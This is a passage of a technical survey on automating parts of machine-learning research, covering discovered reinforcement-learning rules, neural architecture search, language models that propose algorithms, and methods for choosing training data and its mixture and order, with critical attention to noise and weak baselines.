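The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless for training. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, train on those targets. The program measures how well the updated agents perform, then works backwards through their updates to find how changing the meta-network would have increased their reward. It makes that change, and the agents continue training with the updated rule. To save memory, the researchers recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them all.

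Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, where it beat existing hand-designed rules. They then froze it and used it to train new agents in other environments. It also beat earlier methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, though it had not been trained on any of them. For a second rule, Disco103, they added the ProcGen games and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the training set. They also used both rules to train agents for the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban, and describe the results as competitive or better. Performance improved as they added more varied environments and more experience.

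Training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 168 core-months. That is far less than VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, though the chips are not directly comparable. Disco57 reached its best result after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total.

In a commentary for *Nature*, Lehman (2025) called the transfer to new tasks impressive but said it did not put AI close to improving itself without human guidance. People had designed the space of possible rules, and a truly different kind of reinforcement learning would lie outside it. The meta-gradient moves through that space in small steps, which Lehman thought unlikely to produce endless innovation. The method also does not make it easier to choose a good reward. Lehman reported that researchers were leaning towards language models that write new algorithms as code.

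### Disco103 in other people's tests

Two tests from November 2026 used the released Disco103 rule in very different conditions. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks. For the four Atari games, the agents received the console's memory as input instead of images. DQN did better on four of the six tasks, and Disco103 on the other two. On a simulated lunar landing, the average scores were 188 for DQN and 94 for Disco103, while on the game Qbert they were 409 and 874. DQN agents always took the action they rated highest, while Disco103 agents chose actions at random according to the probabilities they assigned, which may have lowered Disco103's scores. Still, these results give a team with a small problem little reason to expect Disco103 to outperform DQN.

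Gaspard also tested whether a rule could be trained on artificial games that take little compute. Training used 16 games generated by random neural networks and took about 616 GPU-hours. In all 26 games tested, including the six human-designed tasks, agents learned better with the trained rule than with the same meta-network before training. DQN beat the trained rule in 25 of the 26 games.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired agents trained by Disco103 with partners that were also learning, and compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-written rule for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation test, the Disco103 team's score rose by 1.07 during training, but when the trained agent was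 paired with its partner's original, untrained version, it scored 0.12 less than before training, so a team's score is a poor guide to how well a rule has trained any one agent.

### The rules that train language models

Neither test involved a language model. Developers often use reinforcement learning after pretraining, and *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names two hand-written algorithms, PPO and GRPO, as the main ones in use. So although a language model can learn from its prompt by a procedure that nobody wrote, hand-written formulas usually determine how its weights change. Some developers may use a discovered rule without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Oh would lead reinforcement learning at Ineffable Intelligence, a company associated with his DiscoRL co-author David Silver.

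GRPO is simple enough to work out by hand. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward *r*. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out, the rule then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

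As Lehman expected, researchers have begun using language models to search for better reinforcement learning rules. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to propose changes to GRPO, write the code, interpret the results and record lessons for later attempts. They used each version to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 mathematics problems. They tested 64 algorithms, including GRPO. The best one changed how GRPO scales rewards when correct answers are rare, and raised the weighted average score on six sets of questions from 47.8 to 52.5.

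About 3.3 of those 4.6 points (the difference before rounding) come from one 30-question competition, AIME 2025. With 32 attempts per question, the original model solved eight questions and the new one solved 13. The new algorithm did slightly worse than GRPO on two of the other sets. The search also used the same weighted average to choose its winners, so the best of 64 versions probably owes some of its lead to luck. All versions had the same learning rate and batch size, which may have suited some better than others. A convincing test would need new questions, several seeds and separate tuning for GRPO.

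*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more ambitious search, in which a language model has to invent a new learning rule. The model's instructions forbid Q-learning, actor-critic and policy-gradient methods, the families that include DQN, PPO and GRPO.

A learned rule can also lead researchers to a formula. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers meta-learned one component of a rule related to PPO, studied the result, and wrote a short formula based on it. The formula achieved state-of-the-art results in simulated robotics tasks. Like Lion, it is easier to adopt than a neural network because engineers can reason about it.

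## Choosing the network's architecture

Architecture search changes how many layers a network has, what each one computes and how they connect. The outer loops described so far leave this structure fixed and change how the network learns. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides the task into three choices. The search space is the set of networks that the program may build. The search method determines which of them to try next, and the evaluation method estimates how good each network is. People usually make all three choices, and the search space often matters more than the search method.

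### Training every candidate

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small recurrent network, called the controller, to generate an architecture as a list of settings. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller picks the height, width and number of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), choosing each from four options. This gives 64 possible layers, so a 15-layer network can take about 10²⁷ forms before the controller adds extra connections between layers.

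A program trains each proposed network on 45,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward *R* is that accuracy cubed. The controller's weights then follow the gradient

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\,(R_k-b)$$

where *m* is the number of networks in the batch, *aₜ* is the controller's *t*-th choice and *b* is a running average of past rewards. If a network reaches 92% when *b* corresponds to 90%, then *R* − *b* is 0.779 − 0.729 = 0.05, and every choice that went into that network becomes slightly more likely. That includes the bad choices, so the controller needs many networks to tell good choices from bad ones.

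Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) puts the duration at two weeks, which comes to about 270,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly as many as SmolLM3's main run, though on much older GPUs. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar hand-designed network and 3.46% for the best hand-designed one. At the end, people tuned the best network's learning rate and other settings. They also added 40 filters to each layer, which cut its error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

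In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with a population of networks. The program draws a few at random, copies the best of them with a small change, trains the copy and discards the oldest member of the population. Discarding the oldest instead of the worst keeps a design from surviving on one lucky score, because its copies must score well too. On the same hardware, evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning did. A scaled-up version of AmoebaNet-A, the best network evolution found, reached a record 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

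### Sharing weights between candidates

Most of the compute in these searches went into training networks that the program then threw away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that avoids this. ENAS treats every candidate as part of one large graph with a single set of weights. Each candidate uses the weights along its own paths, so the program can score it without training it from scratch.

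Sharing weights among candidate networks makes the estimates of their performance less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing keeps any one network from getting the weights that suit it best. The program ranks candidates by how well they perform with the shared weights, then retrains only the top-ranked one.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, also dropped the sampling of separate candidates. They put every possible operation on each connection at once and blended the outputs:

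$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal O}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

Here 𝒪 is the set of operations, and each operation *o* has an adjustable score *α*. If a convolution has a score of 2, pooling has 1 and "no connection" has 0, their shares of the blend are 67%, 24% and 9%. The shares change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can choose the architecture by solving

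$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathcal L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

The scores should minimise the loss on validation data after the weights *w* have been fitted to the training data. Training the weights fully for every change in the scores would take far too long, so DARTS alternates single steps on the scores and the weights. Each score update accounts for only one training step of the weights, which can introduce the short-horizon bias that also affects learned optimizers. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the highest scores. This changes the network abruptly, since an operation that supplied 67% of a blend now supplies all of it, and the final network therefore needs training from scratch.

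Liu and colleagues report that an earlier search by reinforcement learning took 2,000 GPU-days, AmoebaNet's evolutionary search took 3,150, ENAS took half a GPU-day and DARTS took a few GPU-days. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.76% for DARTS and 2.55% for the best evolved network.

### Random search as a control

A search method should find better networks than random choice from the same space. Zoph and Le ran this comparison, and their controller did better. Later comparisons were weaker. Li and Talwalkar found that, on a language task, the ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random network and the DARTS paper with eight. Li and Talwalkar's own random search tried more than 300 networks in the two GPU-days that DARTS used, because it stopped training poor ones early.

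They also combined random choice with weight sharing. Each training step updates the shared weights of one randomly drawn network. After training, the program scores 2,000 random networks with those weights and retrains the best. The table shows results on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

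| Method | Test perplexity | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed network | 54.4 | Not applicable |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 |

When Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing search with new seeds, it reached only 56.5, which was 1.0 worse than before. That difference is five times the gap between random search and DARTS, so the experiment cannot show which is better, though DARTS, the more elaborate method, had no clear advantage. They also checked 12 conference papers on new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

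*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) tested eight architecture search methods on five image datasets. It compared each method with the average random network from the same search space, trained the same way. The methods did worse than that average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only one method beat it on all five datasets.

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. The networks' accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03%, so picking the best one would have gained only about half a point over the average. Better training techniques, such as distorting the images more strongly and training for longer, raised accuracy by more than three points. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Most of the networks' quality came from how people had arranged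 the repeating blocks, which the search could not change. Noise made the networks even harder to rank. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 networks with a different random seed, about a quarter of all pairs changed order.

### EfficientNet and the retuned ResNets

Some searches did produce networks that people adopted. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched for high accuracy with little arithmetic by maximising

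$$\text{accuracy}\times\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{target}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

Doubling the operations multiplies this score by about 0.95, so it raises the score only if accuracy rises by more than about 5%, for example from 77% to 81%. The search selected EfficientNet-B0, which reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.39 billion operations per image. ResNet-50, which people designed in 2015, reached 76.0% with 4.1 billion.

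Tan and Le then enlarged B0 in steps, each multiplying the number of layers by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the number of layers and to the squares of the width and resolution, so each step roughly doubles it (1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9). The largest version matched the best published accuracy, 84.3%, with 8.4 times fewer weights.

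The older networks in such comparisons had been trained with older methods. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trained a 200-layer ResNet with up-to-date methods, and its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.2% with no change in structure. Two small, well-known structural changes raised it to 83.4%. With a different way of scaling up, their ResNets trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets on TPUs at similar accuracy. EfficientNet's search had counted operations instead of measuring time, and chips run some operations much less efficiently than others. One of the researchers on the ResNet study, Barret Zoph, had helped start the field with the controller.

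In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised the plain ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 80.4% by changing only the training recipe. The recipe also improved several other networks, so ResNet-50 is not necessarily the better design. But the 4.3-point gain is about four times the 1.1-point gap between ResNet-50 and B0 in the original comparison. B0 still uses a tenth of the arithmetic, which can matter on a phone.

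### Searches that start from the Transformer

David So and colleagues found the Evolved Transformer (2019) through an evolutionary search that began with copies of the Transformer. According to *AutoTrans* (2020), it beat the original on four translation benchmarks. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000. The same paper describes a DARTS-style search that cost about $1,250 and produced slightly better results in three of four runs.

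Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested the Evolved Transformer along with dozens of hand-designed changes, using models with about 223 million weights. The Evolved Transformer finished pretraining with a loss of 1.863, compared with 1.838 for the ordinary Transformer. On English–German translation the two scored almost the same, with 26.58 for the Evolved Transformer and 26.62 for the ordinary one. The evolved version used 11% less arithmetic per step but completed 12% fewer steps per second.

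Most of the other changes did not help either. Those that did were usually minor, added weights or computation, or came from the codebase used for the comparison. Narang and colleagues gave every variant the same hyperparameters, which may have put some at a disadvantage. When they tried 25 configurations of one variant, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) gave evolution far more freedom by representing the Transformer as a list of basic operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices, that the search could rewrite. Of random programs of the Transformer's length, 78% failed within five minutes of training, so the search again had to start from the Transformer. It tried about 25,000 candidates. Stopping weak ones early cut the average trial from 24 TPU-hours to 1.1, for a total of about 28,000 TPU-hours.

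The winning program contained several useless changes, including one that multiplied values by −1.12. The researchers kept two others that reliably helped. One squares the output of the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, so −2 still becomes 0 but 3 becomes 9. The other mixes each token's attention inputs with those of the two tokens before it.

So and colleagues reported that Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than T5, an earlier Google model. The table gives the TPU-hours that models of about 540 million weights took to reach two levels of perplexity. The strengthened Transformer includes improvements that other researchers had already published.

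| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Strengthened Transformer | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Against the stronger baseline, the speed-up is 1.2 times at the first target and 2 times at the second. Anyone can inflate such figures by training the baseline for longer than necessary, as So and colleagues acknowledge. With the more favourable figure, each long run saves 8,200 TPU-hours, and by the fourth run the total saving is at least as large as the compute used for the search, if we ignore the difference between the two generations of TPU.

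In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 changes on models with 1.2 billion weights. One of them, squared ReLU, raised the average score on 12 sets of questions from 48.3% to 48.8%. With 19 changes, about one would pass an ordinary significance test by luck, so the researchers applied a stricter test, which squared ReLU did not pass.

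Two changes did, including HybridNorm, which rescales values before the attention step but after the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Primer's search had found a similar arrangement. At the next size, 3 billion weights, training with HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds. A different recipe might have prevented this, but a search confined to small models would not have revealed the problem.

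The Tencent tests also show that scoring candidates by loss alone is risky. One replacement for the usual attention formula raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

### Search under hardware limits

Search has been more useful for making trained models faster to run. In 2024 Akhiad Bercovich and colleagues at Nvidia introduced Puzzle, which looks for a version of an existing model that runs faster on a given chip. In each layer of Llama-3.1-70B, it can separately keep, shrink or remove the attention and feed-forward steps. That gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible networks across 80 layers.

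Puzzle estimates the quality of most of these networks from their parts, without testing them whole. It trains each replacement part to imitate the original, swaps the parts in one at a time and measures how much quality the network loses. A solver then picks the combination with the smallest total loss that meets limits on memory and speed. Adding up the losses assumes that they are independent, which can be wrong because a network may work well without either one of two layers but badly without both. A final round of training recovers some of the lost quality. The resulting network has 51 billion weights, fits on one H100 GPU and produces text 2.17 times as fast as the original, with 98.4% of its accuracy.

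Jet-Nemotron, which Yuxian Gu and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2025, also starts from a trained model. The search determines which layers keep full attention and which faster kind of attention replaces it in the others, though people designed the new attention block. A Jet-Nemotron model with 2 billion weights generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as a Qwen3 model of similar size, with comparable accuracy. The speedup was largest on very long texts, where full attention is slowest.

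The company Liquid AI searches for new architectures before training. Its 2024 method, STAR, encodes designs as strings of numbers and evolves them in models of about 125 million weights. Some of these designs needed up to 90% less memory than a Transformer to store earlier tokens. For its 2025 LFM2 models, the company measured speed and memory use on the processors of phones and similar devices. The search produced a simple layout, which in the version with 1.2 billion weights has ten short-convolution blocks and six attention blocks.

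A program can measure a design's speed and memory use in seconds and with little noise, but it must estimate the design's final quality from a short training run. This helps explain why search does well at making models more efficient. However, Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron start from a model that people designed, and they make it more efficient to run without reducing the compute needed to train it in the first place.

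### Language models that propose architectures

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a July 2025 paper by Yixiu Liu and colleagues, describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models run the search for new architectures. The system proposed changes to DeltaNet, a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, then wrote the code, ran the tests and analysed the results. In 1,773 experiments, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, it found 106 designs that its creators called state of the art.

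The first trials used models with about 20 million weights, and the later ones about 340 million. The Tencent results show that performance at these sizes may be a poor guide to models ten times larger. The number of trials is also a problem, because even if every design were exactly as good as the baseline, noise alone would put about 40 of 1,773 more than two standard deviations above it. Part of each design's score also came from a language model's rating of it, and people had limited the search to one family of attention.

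In *AutoResearch-RL*, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) let a language model edit a whole training script. Each edited script runs for five minutes on one GPU, and the program keeps the edit if the loss falls. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to propose better edits. Jain and colleagues report losses of 2.847 bits per byte for a hand-tuned baseline, 2.791 for random search, 2.734 for GPT-4o without this extra training and 2.681 for their own system.

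These figures are weak evidence. Jain and colleagues write that they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights are not public. The comparison model was GPT-4o, so the last gap could reflect the difference between the two models. Their formula implies that stopping bad trials early should allow about 1.5 times as many trials per hour, but they report 1.35, and the system ran only 101 trials, compared with 93 for random search. A loss of 2.7 bits per byte is also strangely high. An ordinary file compressor needs just under 3 bits per byte for English text, and a trained language model should beat that by a much wider margin.

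Even if the numbers are right, the discoveries are modest. The system raised one learning rate, lowered a weight decay, relaxed a limit on gradients at the start of training, added two layers, and normalised the values used for attention scores. Researchers already knew all these techniques.

### What open models owe to search

One function found by automated search is now very widely used. Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 all use SwiGLU, a feed-forward step built around the function *x* × sigmoid(*x*). Prajit Ramachandran and colleagues at Google found this function, which they called Swish, in a 2017 search, although other researchers had already described it without one. Noam Shazeer combined it with a gate by hand in 2020 to make SwiGLU. Narang and colleagues found SwiGLU to be one of the few changes to the Transformer that clearly helped. Several of Nvidia's Nemotron models use Primer's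 squared ReLU.

Search produced the whole layout of Liquid AI's LFM2 and of the Nemotron models that Nvidia derived from Llama with Puzzle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and most of its competitors are built on attention, the Transformer and the use of specialised sub-networks, all of which people invented. Developers rarely explain how they chose a number such as 61 layers, so some searches may have gone unreported. Still, the known uses of search fall far short of the takeover that Chollet forecast for 2029.

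### Why the search space limits the gain

An architecture search can do no better than the best network in its search space. When people fill the space with good options, as in DARTS, a randomly chosen network performs almost as well as the best one. Adding bad options would increase the search's advantage over random choice, but mostly because the search would avoid mistakes that an engineer would not have made.

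Widening the search space raises this ceiling but makes good networks much rarer. Suppose a new design needs five changes at once, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a random edit. Only one candidate in 10 billion would contain all five, and Primer's search tried 25,000. An evolutionary search can reach such a design step by step only if the intermediate versions also score well. This requirement keeps the search close to its starting point, which is one reason Primer was still recognisably a Transformer.

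A language model can make all five changes in one edit, because it can write code with a purpose. This gives it an advantage over random mutation and removes the need for a fixed list of options. The evaluation method then becomes the main limit. If a design pulls ahead only after a day of training, a five-minute trial will miss it, and tests on a small model won't show a failure that appears only at 3 billion weights. A team that lets an agent edit the code freely should set aside enough compute to retest the few best designs at larger sizes, with several seeds and a retuned baseline.

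## Choosing the training data and its order

Better data can save more compute than a better update rule. In fair tests, Muon trained language models 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to filter out unhelpful text, which saved up to 46.6% of the compute on messy datasets, a speed-up of almost 1.9 times. The filter helped little on a dataset that people had already cleaned.

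An update rule affects how quickly a network learns from its examples, but it can't make up for useless ones. If a quarter of the training text is garbled, a quarter of the training steps will be used on garbled text under any update rule. Choosing the examples well can also slow the growth in the number needed as the target error shrinks, which is a bigger gain than a constant speed-up.

### How far careful choice can cut the number of labels

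In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta explains the best case with points on a line. Points below an unknown threshold are labeled 0 and points above it are labeled 1. The learner has to estimate the threshold closely enough to mislabel at most a fraction ε of new points. With *m* randomly chosen examples, the gap between the highest point labeled 0 and the lowest point labeled 1 typically covers about 1/*m* of the data, and the threshold could be anywhere in that gap. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labels, or about 1,000 for ε = 0.001.

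An active learner can draw the same 1,000 points without labels, sort them, and request the label of the middle one. The threshold lies in the lower half if that label is 1 and in the upper half if it is 0. Each label halves the range, so about log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 labels are enough. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the exact limit as log₂(*m*) + 1. The number of labels needed for an error of ε drops from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε), which for an error of one in a million means about 20 labels instead of about a million. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites this result in its case for letting a model choose its own data.

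The advantage of choosing which points to label can disappear when one category is rare. Suppose the label is 1 only inside a narrow interval that covers 0.1% of the data and could lie in any of 1,000 places. Binary search can't start until the learner has found a point inside the interval, and each 0 rules out only one place. Dasgupta proved that in this case every method needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε for some targets. If the interval covers 10% of the data, random sampling finds it after about ten labels on average, and binary search can then locate its edges.

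Noise also limits the gain. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) considered problems where even the best available classifier gets a fraction η of the data wrong. They proved that getting within ε of that classifier's error rate can take on the order of *d*η²/ε² labels, where *d* measures how flexible the classifiers are. Random sampling needs about *d*η/ε², so in the worst case active choice reduces the number of labels only by a factor of 1/η, or tenfold when η is 10%. Most of the labels are for hard cases near the boundary. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the logarithmic saving returns if the classifier may decline to answer such cases.

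These results are measured in labels, but pretraining a language model requires no human labeling because the next token is the label. The main constraint is compute, and choosing examples saves compute only if scoring an example takes much less of it than training on that example.

### Ordering examples by hand

In the oldest kind of curriculum, people define difficulty and sort the data from easy to hard. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained image classifiers with easy examples first, hard examples first, or examples in random order. In each case the training set grew over time, following one of 180 schedules. None of the three orders was significantly better than ordinary training. But putting easy examples first helped when the researchers cut the run from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or fewer, or when some labels were wrong.

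Language models usually see most of their text only once, so their training may resemble the short runs more closely. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models using six measures of difficulty, such as how well the text compresses. The successful curricula reached the baseline's best score in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Starting with a curriculum and then switching to random order gave a lasting gain of up to 3.5%.

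These numbers may overstate the benefit of ordering the data. In the test with a strict easy-to-hard order, most of the early lead had disappeared by the end of training. The three main experiments covered 30 combinations of difficulty measure and ordering with only one model each, so luck probably contributed to the best results. The learning rate was also constant, unlike in most training recipes. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of order on training stability shrink in larger models. It also notes that sorting by difficulty changes when the model sees each source, so either the difficulty order or the timing of sources could explain a gain.

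A more common practice is to save the best data for the end of the run. Its success depends on how the learning rate changes during training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped. When the rate had been falling gradually throughout training, adding more curated data scored slightly worse than leaving the data mix unchanged, perhaps because the rate was already too low for the model to adapt.

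*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to decide where in training to place high-quality data. Researchers run the finished model over its training data again, in the original order, and look for the stretch with the lowest loss. Placing high-quality data there gave the best validation loss. If the learning rate falls in steps, the best place can be well before the end of training. A data order that a program finds under one learning-rate schedule may therefore be wrong for another.

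### Bandits that follow learning progress

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a bandit algorithm to pick the next task during training. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards, such as slot machines. This one keeps a weight for each task, picks tasks with higher weights more often, and raises a task's weight when that task gives a high reward. It also makes 5% of its choices at random, so it keeps trying tasks that gave low rewards earlier.

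One of the rewards is prediction gain, the drop in loss on a batch after the network trains on it:

$$\nu = L(x,\theta) - L(x,\theta')$$

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90 on one task and from 2.00 to 1.99 on another, and both take the same time, the reward for the first is ten times as large.

In one test, the network had to copy a sequence of bits a given number of times. The 169 tasks covered every combination of length and repeats from 1 to 13, and the goal was to master the hardest. Training only on the hardest task failed completely. The best bandit, which rewarded growth in the network's complexity instead of prediction gain, led the network to master the hardest task about twice as fast as picking tasks uniformly at random. The bandit moved from short sequences with many repeats to long sequences with few.

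Several other rewards did no better than uniform choice, and some did much worse. Graves and colleagues call uniform choice "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that gradients from the tasks on which the network is improving fastest dominate training anyway, so uniform choice already includes a kind of curriculum.

Prediction gain is also biased towards noise. A network can lower its loss on one batch of random labels by partly memorising them, although this doesn't help it predict the next batch. Graves and colleagues showed that, on average, prediction gain equals true progress plus a term that depends on how much the gradients vary. Measuring the drop in loss on a fresh batch from the same task removes the bias but makes the reward less steady.

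ODM, a 2023 bandit method by Alon Albalak and colleagues, adjusts the proportions of a language model's data sources during pretraining, according to *CausalMix* (2026). *FastMix* (2026) concludes that methods of this kind are generally weaker and less stable than methods that use small models to choose a fixed mixture beforehand.

### Mixture weights from proxy models

DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets the mixture in three steps:

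1. Train a small reference model on an ordinary mixture.
2. Train a proxy model, and keep raising the weight of sources where its loss is furthest above the reference model's.
3. Average the weights over the proxy's run and use them to train the large model.

The update for the weight *p* of source *j* is

$$p_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\,p_j \exp\big(\eta \max(L_j - L_j^{\text{ref}},\,0)\big)$$

where η is a step size and *Z* makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose two sources start at 50% each, η is 1, and the proxy's loss is 0.5 above the reference on code and 0.1 above it on books. The new weights are 60% and 40%. Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is unpredictable for any model, and raw loss would lead to more and more of it. Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million weights to set the mixture for one with 8 billion, which reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6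 times fewer steps.

RegMix, which Qian Liu and colleagues published in 2024, trains many tiny models on different data mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. In the set-up that *GEM* (2026) describes, RegMix used 256 models with a million weights each, trained on a billion tokens each. DoReMi used two models with 120 million weights each, trained on 10 billion tokens each. RegMix therefore used about 11% of DoReMi's compute, estimated by multiplying weights by tokens.

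In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared existing mixing methods, including DoReMi, with taking equal amounts from every source. They trained models with 160 million weights on six combinations of sources. No existing method beat equal amounts on all six, and the worst result was 6.9 perplexity points worse than equal amounts, even though these methods used extra training runs.

The methods assumed roughly the right form for the relationship between mixture and loss, but used the wrong parameter values. DoReMi's update, for example, implicitly assumes that training on one source affects only the loss on that source. Chen and colleagues' method, Aioli, estimates during the run how training on each source affects the loss on the others. It beat mixing the sources in equal amounts on all six combinations, but by only 0.27 points on average.

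The best mixture also changes with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with a larger share of knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. A mixture chosen using models with millions of weights may therefore contain too much code for a large model. A team should include a mixture with equal amounts of each kind of data in its comparison, and repeat the comparison at a second model size.

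### Scoring individual documents

Mixture weights treat all documents from a source alike. DataRater scores each piece of text with a network of 50 million parameters. During meta-training, texts with higher scores have more influence on an inner model's gradient. After two updates to the inner model, DataRater measures that model's loss on held-out text and uses the meta-gradient to adjust the scorer. Calian and colleagues used eight inner models with 400 million parameters each and restarted them periodically, so the scorer was trained with inner models at different stages of training.

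A program then uses the scorer to discard the lowest-scoring text. The best share to discard was 10% for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages; 50% for an uncleaned version of C4; and 75% for the Pile, a mixed collection with little filtering. These shares were the same for models from 50 million to a billion weights. Discarding 75% means scoring four texts for every one used, so it also requires a large supply of raw text.

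Looking only two updates ahead risks short-horizon bias. Calian and colleagues tried up to eight and saw little difference, though eight is still a tiny fraction of a full run. Meta-training took 58.4% as much compute as one run of a billion-weight model. At the best measured saving of 46.6% per run, the total savings exceed that amount by the second run. On C4, performance on some measures never matched the baseline, so a team with clean data might never recover the compute.

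The scores also depend on the chosen target, which was faster learning of the same dataset. DataRater gave lower scores to scanning errors and broken text encodings, but also to text in languages other than English, because the Pile is more than 97% English. DataRater removes the need to write filtering rules, but people still have to choose the target, and a developer of a multilingual model would need a different one.

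### Differentiating through a whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) work backwards through the whole training run instead of two updates. For each example in the pool, they compute how giving it slightly more weight at one training step would change the final loss on a target task. The program then adds copies of examples that would lower the loss, removes copies of those that would raise it, and repeats.

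Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves memory by storing only some of the training states and recomputing the rest. For a run of *T* steps, it stores about *k* log*ₖ*(*T*) states and takes as much computation as 1 + log*ₖ*(*T*) training runs, where *k* is a number the user chooses. For 1,024 steps, *k* = 2 means storing 20 states and doing as much computation as 11 training runs, while *k* = 32 means 64 states and three runs. With ordinary networks, the resulting gradients were often infinite, so the researchers also had to change the networks to make the final loss respond more smoothly.

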